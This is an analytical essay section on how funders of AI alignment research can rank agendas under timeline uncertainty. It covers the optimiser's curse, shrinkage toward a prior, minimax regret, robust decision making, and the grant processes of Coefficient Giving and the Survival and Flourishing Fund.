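A funder can use sensitivity tests to find which guesses matter most, but these tests don't fix an error that arises even when every guess is unbiased. The agenda that ranks first probably does so partly because its estimate is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the phenomenon in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

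The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. But Smith and Winkler acknowledged in a 2007 correction to their simulation that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than their original paper suggested. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

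In the three-agenda example, oversight came first and theory last, but only 0.2 separated them. If the agendas were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate would be about 1.7 too high on average, far more than that gap.

Oversight might still be a reasonable choice. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the choice itself needn't be bad, but the estimate of what it will achieve is too optimistic. That optimism matters when the funder compares alignment grants with other uses of money or decides whether to wait for information. Gelman describes someone who learns which situation they are in, then picks the option with the higher estimate. Averaging the estimates for the chosen options overstates the value of the whole plan. The value-of-information calculations in the previous section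 have the same structure, so if the payoff estimates are noisy, some of the apparent gain from switching agendas is just estimation error.

### Shrinking the noisier estimate

Picking the option with the highest estimated value works poorly when some estimates are much noisier than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it was usually not the best charity. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

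Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which they called "disciplined skepticism". It averages the estimate with a prior, meaning what the analyst would have expected of such an option before evaluating it:

**corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior**

**α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)**

In titotal's simulation, α is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With the correction, the choice between the best-looking charity of each kind was right 75% of the time, compared with about 30% without it.

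Suppose an alignment funder's typical grant is worth 4 and the true values of grants have a standard deviation of 3. These numbers and the estimates below are invented.

| | Estimate | Spread of errors | α | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Theory | 9 | 6 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

Theory looked 50% better than oversight and ends up slightly worse. Its estimate would have to exceed 12 for it to come out ahead.

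A large error alone doesn't justify a large correction, because α depends on the ratio between the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors. If a few theory grants achieve an enormous amount and most achieve little, their true values might have a standard deviation of 12. Then α is 0.8 for theory too, and its corrected value is 8.0. So a funder who backs theory and one who doesn't may disagree about how much the true values of theory grants vary.

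For alignment agendas, the funder has to guess both spreads, and bad guesses could make the corrected ranking worse than the original. The correction also goes too far if it treats errors that the agendas share as independent, because a mistaken assumption that inflates all three estimates equally doesn't affect their order.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people can rarely make this correction with a formula. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Ranking charities by estimated value alone is like choosing the second restaurant, because it ignores how much evidence supports each estimate.

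Karnofsky was particularly suspicious of huge claims with thin evidence. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is corrected to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so larger claims end up with lower values. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Donors often try to be cautious by assuming a 90% or 99% chance that their estimate is worthless. On this model, a flat discount can be far too small, because the right discount grows with the claim.

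Karnofsky put more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The formula for α shows why. If four independent analyses each value theory at 9, with an error of 6 as before, their average has an error of only 3. The weight on that average rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and theory's corrected value becomes 6.5, higher than oversight's 5.6. Four analyses that all rely on the same timeline forecast would provide much less support.

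GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) develops this into a general method. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model and accepts the result. Karnofsky worries that one badly wrong or missing input can ruin that result. Cluster thinking combines several perspectives on a decision and limits the weight of any uncertain one. For example, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times better. An alignment funder might consider the expected-value model alongside experts' opinions of the agenda, the record of similar research and the quality of the team. Cluster thinking would probably reject theoretical research if only the model favoured it.

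The drawback of this caution is that unusual ideas have to meet a higher standard, and preparing for AI takeover was one such idea. Karnofsky admitted that he at first resisted arguments about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised.

### Are unstated weights any safer?

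Ord replied in the comments under the 2011 post that Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. Raw estimates are a poor guide, but that is a reason to adjust them. Ord also questioned the shape of the prior, because the conclusion that bolder claims deserve less weight depends on a bell curve, and the values of some kinds of action don't follow one. Where a few options are far better than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be true.

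Replacing the calculation with judgement doesn't avoid the optimiser's curse either. As titotal points out, a gut feeling is also an estimate with an error, so ranking agendas by gut feeling still favours whichever the funder overrates, perhaps more strongly than a calculation would. Counting how many perspectives favour each agenda has a similar problem, because the winner is likely to be one that looks better than it is from several perspectives. And a funder who never writes down the weights can't discover that the perspectives overlap, or that one of them determined the choice.

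Karnofsky agreed that outsiders can check a formula, but thought a rough formula loses more in accuracy than it gains in transparency. By 2014 he was also arguing that the world needs more sequence thinking, since explicit models expose assumptions and lead to deeper understanding. He wanted people to use explicit models to investigate a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

I think checking intuitions matters more for alignment than for most charity, because no later result will show which ones were wrong. A funder can still overrule the model, but should record by how much and why, so that others can dispute the adjustment. GiveWell does something like this for deworming programmes. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the effect in the main study by 0.13 because so much depends on one experiment.

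### Rules that need no probabilities

A funder who doesn't trust the probabilities at all can use a decision rule that leaves them out. Maximin picks the agenda whose worst payoff is highest. Minimax regret looks at how much the funder could miss out on. The regret in a scenario is the gap between the payoff of the chosen agenda and that of the best one, and the rule picks the agenda whose largest regret is smallest. Applied to the three-agenda example, the regrets are:

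| Scenario | Oversight | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, no slowdown | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Early AI, delayed by a slowdown | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| AI in about ten years | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| AI in twenty years or more | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **11** | **7** | **10** |
| **Smallest payoff** | **1** | **3** | **0** |

Both rules choose interpretability. Yet interpretability never has the highest expected value, whatever the probability of the slowdown scenario. It beats oversight only when that probability is above 11.9%, and beats theory only when it is below 10.8%. (Changing the other probabilities can put it first. Moving five percentage points from each of the first and last scenarios to "AI in about ten years" is enough.)

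At the original probabilities, choosing interpretability for this protection lowers the expected value by only 0.15, or 2.5% of what is achievable. A funder who can split the money may do better still, and the safest portfolio may not include the safest single grant. With constant returns, putting half into oversight and half into theory has a largest regret of 5.5, a smallest payoff of 5 and an expected value of 5.8, all better than interpretability's figures.

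### What these rules cost

Without probabilities, the choice depends much more on which scenarios are listed. If the funder drops "AI in twenty years or more" from the table, the largest regret for oversight falls from 11 to 4, and both rules switch to oversight. If the funder instead keeps that scenario and adds a fifty-year treaty under which theory is worth 20, interpretability 2 and oversight 0, minimax regret picks theory. It does so even if the chance of such a treaty is one in a million, in which case adding it would barely change the expected values.

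RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a similar danger in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. People often argue for planning for AI to arrive early because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Taken to an extreme, that argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, because people can always point to some possible catastrophe.

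Minimax regret also depends on which agendas are being compared. If someone proposes a fourth agenda worth 20 in a slowdown and nothing otherwise, the largest regrets become 12 for oversight, 11 for interpretability, 10 for theory and 12 for the new agenda. The rule now selects theory instead of interpretability, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Maximin doesn't have this problem, but it can't rank the agendas if the funder adds a scenario in which AI arrives next month and no grant can help, because every agenda's worst payoff is then zero.

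Most funders know something about the probabilities. A funder who accepts the published range of 5 to 20% for a slowdown, but no single figure within it, can compromise by comparing expected values across that range. Oversight's expected value falls short of the best agenda's by at most 1.2, theory's by at most 0.9 and interpretability's by at most 0.55. This comparison still favours interpretability for a single grant, and the result no longer depends on events as unlikely as a one-in-a-million treaty.

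### Robust decision making

RAND researchers developed a more elaborate method for questions such as climate policy, where experts disagree about both the probabilities and the model. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) calls any small set of scenarios ultimately arbitrary and recommends generating a very large number by computer. Analysts then look for a strategy that does well enough in most of them, and for ways to adapt it as people learn more.

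The method starts with a plan and searches for the conditions under which it fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Californian water agency used the method to test its long-range plan in 200 possible futures. The plan failed in 120 of them, with costs at least 20% above the original best estimate. These failures came from a combination of less rain, less water reaching the aquifers and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Keeping the same immediate actions but reviewing supply and demand every five years cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency combined such reviews with more water recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25.

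The three-agenda example is small enough to try this by hand. Suppose an agenda does well enough if its expected value is within 10% of the highest.

| Agenda | Slowdown probabilities at which it does well enough |
|---|---|
| Oversight | 0 to 16% |
| Interpretability | 4 to 23% |
| Theory | 7 to 45% |

Theory passes over the widest range overall, but only interpretability passes across the whole published range of 5 to 20%. This test varies only one input, however. If theory's payoffs are double those in the table, interpretability is worth about half as much as theory and fails badly.

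The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the range of futures and the standard for success. But it lets people who disagree about the probabilities argue about a specific weakness. In another of Lempert and colleagues' cases, American officials had concluded that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. RAND's analysis showed that almost any other assumption reversed their conclusion.

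### Plans that survive a failed condition

Dickens, who built the model of when donors should spend, has applied a less formal version of this idea to AI companies' safety plans. He calls a plan depth-first if each step depends on the one before. A plan that needs eight independent conditions to hold, each with a 90% chance, has only a 43% chance of working. Dickens considered Google's April 2025 plan the best from a leading company, but he listed eight conditions it depends on and noted that there were many more.

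Dickens wants more breadth-first plans, in which one measure works if condition A holds, another works if A fails but B holds, and a third needs only C. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding and any one is enough, the plan has an 87.5% chance of working. In practice, the conditions may fail together. For example, three technical measures provide little breadth if they all require a company to delay a profitable model. Splitting the money among several measures might also leave none of them strong enough.

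Google's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has some breadth because it aims both to train models that don't pursue bad goals and to limit the harm if that fails. It also treats a wide range of timelines as plausible and calls for an "anytime" approach that developers could put in place if AI came early. For a funder, this favours agendas that produce useful results along the way. The ten-year theory programme would be a safer investment if its first two years produced methods that people could use without the rest.

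Dickens thought Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher had published the broadest plan, which covers four possible futures and how each could end well. They favour building the ability to switch off dangerous AI development and then halting it. Dickens points out that this strategy also depends on the fewest conditions.

### Testing strategies against AI futures

Recent work on government policy reaches similar conclusions about forecasts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that governments can't base their policy on one forecast of progress to 2030. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use robust decision making and prioritize both capabilities that are useful in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. The second priority gives extreme scenarios some influence on the budget without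 allowing them to dominate it.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and safety research at the leading companies. The second includes strict safety requirements in the near future, which make sense only if AGI comes early. The report supports these classifications with argument, and nobody seems to have tested alignment agendas across a large set of simulated futures.

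RAND also admits that many of its preparations wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, so even its "robust" group depends partly on how long the timeline is. It therefore recommends starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be finished quickly.

RAND suggests signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A funder could use the same signs to decide when to stop funding new ten-year programmes. However, RAND warns against treating them as automatic triggers. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically.

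## Have funders used these models?

The table separates four degrees of use, based on what a funder's own documents show. Those documents may not reveal how the funder chose its grants, because it could run every calculation described so far in a private spreadsheet, or publish a timeline forecast and then ignore it.

| Degree of use | Evidence in the funder's documents |
|---|---|
| Scenario model | Scenario probabilities, payoffs in each scenario, and a rule that turns them into grants |
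| Timelines as a reason | A forecast affects how much the funder spends on AI safety or how it organises the work |
| Marginal value | Grantmakers estimate what more money would achieve, without separate estimates for each scenario |
| No public evidence | Nothing that settles how the funder decides |

A funder in the last row may still have an excellent model that it keeps to itself.

Two philanthropic funders have described their decisions in some detail, but neither describes using a scenario model to set its grants. Coefficient Giving has used timelines as a reason for funding AI safety and for reorganising its staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the donor Jaan Tallinn, calculates its recommended grants from estimates of marginal value. Government programmes, AI companies and other funds may choose research quite differently.

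### A 10% chance within twenty years

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky (2016) gave the forecast behind that decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, defining "transformative" as at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would also find a chance of at least 10%, but highly confident only that it would find at least 1%.

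The best survey he knew of also implied a 10% chance within 20 years. But he suspected the respondents had answered off the cuff, and he gave more weight to long conversations with three junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He admitted that outsiders would find it extremely hard to evaluate a figure based on undocumented conversations.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used this forecast in an argument close to the usual formula. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was working in an expected-value framework, and that the stakes more than made up for a 10% chance of the work being relevant within 20 years. If the work had no value after that, the stakes would have to be more than ten times as high to beat an equally neglected and tractable cause that was certain to matter. With a 1% chance, they would have to be more than 100 times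 as high.

Karnofsky also considered how the payoff from research depends on when AI arrives. He had long doubted that early technical research would be useful, because the AI that eventually mattered might be built very differently from existing systems. He changed his mind for two reasons: this objection is much weaker if AI arrives within 20 years, and researchers had convinced him that some problems were worth working on whenever it arrives.

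This reasoning helped Open Philanthropy compare AI safety with other causes. If Karnofsky had thought the chance of AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have funded the field, but at a lower priority. The reasoning helped much less in choosing between agendas. His list of promising technical problems included learning human values, formal verification and a better theory of what powerful AI should be like, and he didn't assign different dates to them.

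### What Open Philanthropy wanted from a better forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, addressed the same question in much more detail in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. She defined a transformative model as one that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years.

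In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Cotra which decisions depended on when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra said the most important question was whether there was a convincing case that the probability of it arriving within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If so, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI than into other existential risks, and more into existential risks than into other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because it would have a good chance of knowing which institutions would build the AI and what kind of model they would use.

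If there had been no plausible case for AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have favoured slower and broader work, such as programmes for high-school students, long-term efforts to influence political parties, and education in careful reasoning. It would have talked less to today's machine-learning researchers and more to people whose children might become AI researchers.

The forecast only had to show whether a threshold was met, so it didn't need to be precise. Cotra's estimates of the computation required covered about 22 orders of magnitude. The result supported the view Open Philanthropy was already acting on, so its broad priorities stayed the same. The forecast was still worth making because a different result would have changed where the money went. Cotra also expected a good case to help persuade other people to work on the problem, a benefit that the usual value-of-information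 calculation leaves out.

The effect on particular grants is harder to see. When Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines*, its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. One reader thought people should use the report's method to forecast the point of no return instead of transformative AI. The point of no return would be a more useful deadline for a funder of alignment research.

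Cotra had also tried to estimate the value of the last dollar Open Philanthropy would ever spend. A grant made today uses money that would otherwise pay for the last and least valuable grant, so a funder with such an estimate should accept every proposal worth more per dollar than that last grant and reject the rest. This is the same idea as equalising marginal values in a divided budget, but applied across years.

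Cotra's first estimates were crude lower bounds, and making a better one "turned out to be really hard". She switched to listing projects that seemed good on qualitative grounds, hoping the list might lead to a better estimate. When Filan asked whether the timelines work had helped, Cotra said it had taught her about machine learning and introduced her to researchers, but that her project ideas didn't come from any probability of AI by a particular date.

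Cotra reasoned by scenario for at least one project, but the scenarios were about how hard alignment is. The project was to practise supervising models that already know more than the people judging them. For example, people without legal training might try to get honest advice from a model that knows the law. If the first sensible method for aligning AI will work once people have trained the judges and fixed the practical problems, she thought that such experiments would be worth more than theory, because the theory would be easy by assumption. If alignment instead needs a major new insight, she thought the practical work should still go on in parallel.

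A funder could add alignment difficulty to the scenario table, but it would have to estimate how difficulty interacts with when AI arrives. For example, theoretical research may be worth most if alignment is hard and AI comes late.

### A team for short timelines

The threshold that mattered in 2016 and 2020 no longer helps funders much. A funder who accepts the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts before 2028 can be sure that AI safety is relevant within 20 years, but still doesn't know which agenda to fund.

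Coefficient Giving has responded to uncertainty about AI timelines partly by dividing up its staff. In 2025 it created a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. According to *Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving's profile of the team's leader, the team also starts projects that would be especially helpful in that case. The other AI teams specialise by subject and, in Coefficient Giving's words, "hedge across different possible timelines".

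This is the closest that either funder comes to a public portfolio of scenarios. But Coefficient Giving's announcement includes no probability for the short-timeline scenario and no budget for the team, so outsiders can't check whether the budget matches the probability. Its grantmakers may have written down such numbers privately, but there is no public evidence either way.

The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that most of this work is worth doing even if AI takes a long time. A grant can be worth making in every scenario and still achieve half as much as the best alternative in one of them, so this doesn't show that work for early AI would be nearly as useful as the best alternative if AI came late. If it were, a funder could manage without a precise forecast. In the first invented example, if work on current models achieved 90% as much as theory in the late scenario,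 it would be the better choice whenever the chance of early AI was above 13%.

Shorter timelines have also changed how Coefficient Giving finds projects. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff now put more effort into founding organisations, because no one has sent good applications for many of the important gaps. They closed a request for proposals to make time for this. Their wish list includes better ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, which would be useful with today's models, and better technology for verifying international agreements, which would matter most if governments tried to slow AI down.

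Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It says it is moving quickly because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and because a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the new money well, so money received now is worth more than the same amount in two years. This fits Cook and Corlouer's advice to spend faster, but the announcement doesn't cite their model.

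Funders' timelines are difficult to infer from their grants. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will expand rigorous alignment research. That kind of research might take humans a decade, or a couple of years if AI systems can do most of it. Counting safety work by the timeline it assumes would be difficult for the same reason. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts technical staff by subject, and a subject such as interpretability can include both urgent and very long-term projects.

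### How the S-process turns curves into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method much closer to a formal model. The "S" in its S-Process stands for "simulation", according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The process works roughly as follows.

1. A group of recommenders, twelve in 2024, reads the applications.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
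3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them allocate another dollar.
4. Software combines the two sets of curves and simulates the grants that would follow from delegating different amounts to different people.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments. He can also make grants that the process didn't recommend.

In an invented example, a recommender has $800,000 to divide between monitoring and theory. The first dollar for monitoring is worth 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The first dollar for theory is worth 6 units, and the value of further dollars also falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The first $400,000 goes to monitoring, because until then another dollar does more good there than the first dollar would do for theory. The rest is split so that the next dollar would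 do equal good in either. Monitoring ends up with $550,000 and theory with $250,000, and one more dollar would then be worth 4.5 units in either.

This is the equal-marginal-value rule for dividing a budget, but the recommender can draw a curve of any shape instead of assuming logarithmic returns. For example, the curve could show that a small theory group needs $200,000 before it can do anything useful, or that it has no use for more than $500,000.

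SFF recommended grants of about $19 million in the 2024 round. Its process favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them mildly like. The recommenders worked in three tracks (a main track, one on freedom and one on fairness), and 54 of the 80 recipients in the published list got money from only one track. This doesn't prove that recommenders in the other tracks disliked those applicants, because the recommenders may have had better uses for the money.

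SFF also added an artificial recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. It allocated $1.69 million, or about 9% of the total. Three organisations, including the Future Society, received money from this recommender but not from any of the tracks. An agenda that everyone considers second best could benefit in the same way.

The curves also let the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calculate which extra grants it would make with a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed these grants after the 2025 round, which distributed about $35 million. Four of them are shown below.

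| Recipient | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $360,000 | $510,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |

METR goes from fifth place on the list to first, which a simple ranking of applicants could not have shown. Part of the change may come from how SFF divided the last $10 million among the recommenders, because SFF had to extrapolate beyond the amounts Tallinn's curves covered.

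### Do timelines enter the S-process?

In its simulations, SFF uses "scenario" to mean a way of delegating money to recommenders or a total budget, not a possible future for AI. Neither announcement mentions curves that depend on when AI arrives. SFF therefore belongs with the funders that estimate marginal value.

Timelines presumably still affect the results by influencing the recommenders' opinions. The 2024 recommenders included Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Zvi Mowshowitz, who have all written about AI timelines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz again. But a single curve combines a recommender's forecast with their opinion of the research and the team.

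A single overall estimate can hide what people disagree about. Suppose one recommender gives late AI a 60% chance and thinks a theory grant would then do 5 units of good, while another gives it a 20% chance and thinks the grant would do 15. If theory is useless when AI comes early, both value the grant at 3 and appear to agree. If they then both accept a forecast of 40%, the first recommender's estimate falls to 2 and the second's rises to 6. Separate estimates for each scenario would have shown them that they disagreed about how much good the research would do if AI came late.

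Funders can partly avoid assigning probabilities to scenarios by delegating their spending decisions. Suppose a funder gives 80% of its money to someone who is certain AI will come early and nobody will slow it down, and 20% to someone who is certain it will take twenty years or more. In the three-agenda example, the first person would value oversight at 10 and theory at 0, and the second would value them at 1 and 12. Leaving interpretability aside, the first would spend everything on oversight and the second everything on theory, so oversight would get 80% of the money and theory 20%.

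A funder who used the same numbers as probabilities would value oversight at 8.2 and theory at 2.4. Under logarithmic returns, the best split would be 77 to 23, almost the same as under delegation. Under constant returns, the whole budget should go to oversight, and delegation would lose 14% of the achievable value. But the funder's curves for recommenders measure trust in their judgement, which depends on much more than their timelines. A funder might give most of the money to someone who has an implausible forecast but is very good at spotting talented researchers.

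In practice, the S-process mostly divides money between organisations. Every grant in the 2024 list is general support for an organisation or a named project within one. A laboratory with general support can switch from a ten-year project to a two-year one when its forecast changes, so the funder leaves part of the decision about which timeline to plan for to the laboratory.

The process is also rather slow for a world with short timelines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects a round to take six to eight months. It makes smaller "speculation grants" along the way, and most organisations receive that money within a month of approval. One of SFF's special rounds for 2026 better suits long timelines. It offers $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of what SFF planned to distribute that year, for human self-enhancement, including higher intelligence, so that people can keep pace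 with AI. Such enhancement would probably take decades. However, SFF chose the subject to broaden the kinds of work it funds and doesn't describe it as a bet on late AI.

### Why funders don't go further

One explanation is that nobody can measure the payoffs. Cotra's difficulty estimating the value of the last dollar supports this, since that estimate needs only one marginal value, whereas a scenario model needs one for every agenda in every scenario. SFF's recommenders already supply many numbers, but drawing separate curves for four scenarios would quadruple the work. A recommender who assessed all 80 successful applicants in 2024 would have had to draw 320 curves for them alone.

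Staff time is another constraint, which Coefficient Giving calls the main limit on its impact. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers expects a new colleague to distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If that person works 2,000 hours a year, spending a 40-hour week on a model would delay about 2% of the year's grants.

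Whether the model is worth a week of work depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the three-agenda example, adjusting to a higher chance of a slowdown mattered a lot under constant returns, but under logarithmic returns it helped only as much as a 0.4% larger budget would. A grantmaker who expects logarithmic returns could therefore reasonably skip the model.

That excuse is weaker for a large team. If each person distributes $30 million to $100 million, distributing $1 billion takes 10 to 33 people, who can all use the same model. The week then costs at most 0.2% of their combined grants. A shortage of staff doesn't justify a large funder going without a shared set of scenario probabilities, though it is a good reason not to model every application separately.

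A lack of good applications can also limit a model's usefulness. If a model assigns a third of the budget to theory but the good theory groups can use only a twentieth, the funder can't follow that allocation. This matters less for Coefficient Giving now that it founds organisations to fill gaps. It could use a model to decide which organisation to create first, even if the model can't help it choose between existing applicants.

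A commenter on the same post, who has been an SFF recommender, said that SFF hires people for a month or two and that these people move millions of dollars using "common-sense models", such as judging that an organisation seems good and underfunded. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

The grantmaker replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors or because Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to look at it again. The organisation may also be able to use more money productively, but with a lower return than Coefficient Giving requires of its next grant. This last reason follows the same last-dollar rule, so both funders seem to think in terms of marginal value even when they disagree about a grant. The grantmaker also said that new staff would spend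 a large part of their time on strategy for particular fields, where a scenario model would fit naturally.

Confidentiality partly explains why funders haven't published more of their estimates. Coefficient Giving's staff have private information about what past grants achieved, and frank estimates could embarrass the people they fund. SFF lets its recommenders publish their own curves if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. But a funder can publish the probability it assigns to AI before 2030 without revealing anything about an applicant, and Karnofsky did something similar in 2016.

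The last explanation is that funders prefer judgement. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers, including on which grants to make. This is consistent with his earlier objection to taking expected-value estimates literally. This preference isn't limited to AI safety. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, note that the common ways of judging scientific proposals leave the funder's utility function implicit, so reviewers never state how they weigh a small chance of a breakthrough against a safe, modest result.

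SFF's recommenders, though, already turn their judgements into curves and let software calculate the grants from them, so a preference for judgement over numbers doesn't explain SFF's method. They could try scenario estimates with little extra work by drawing separate early-AI and late-AI curves for the few applications where the timing matters most.
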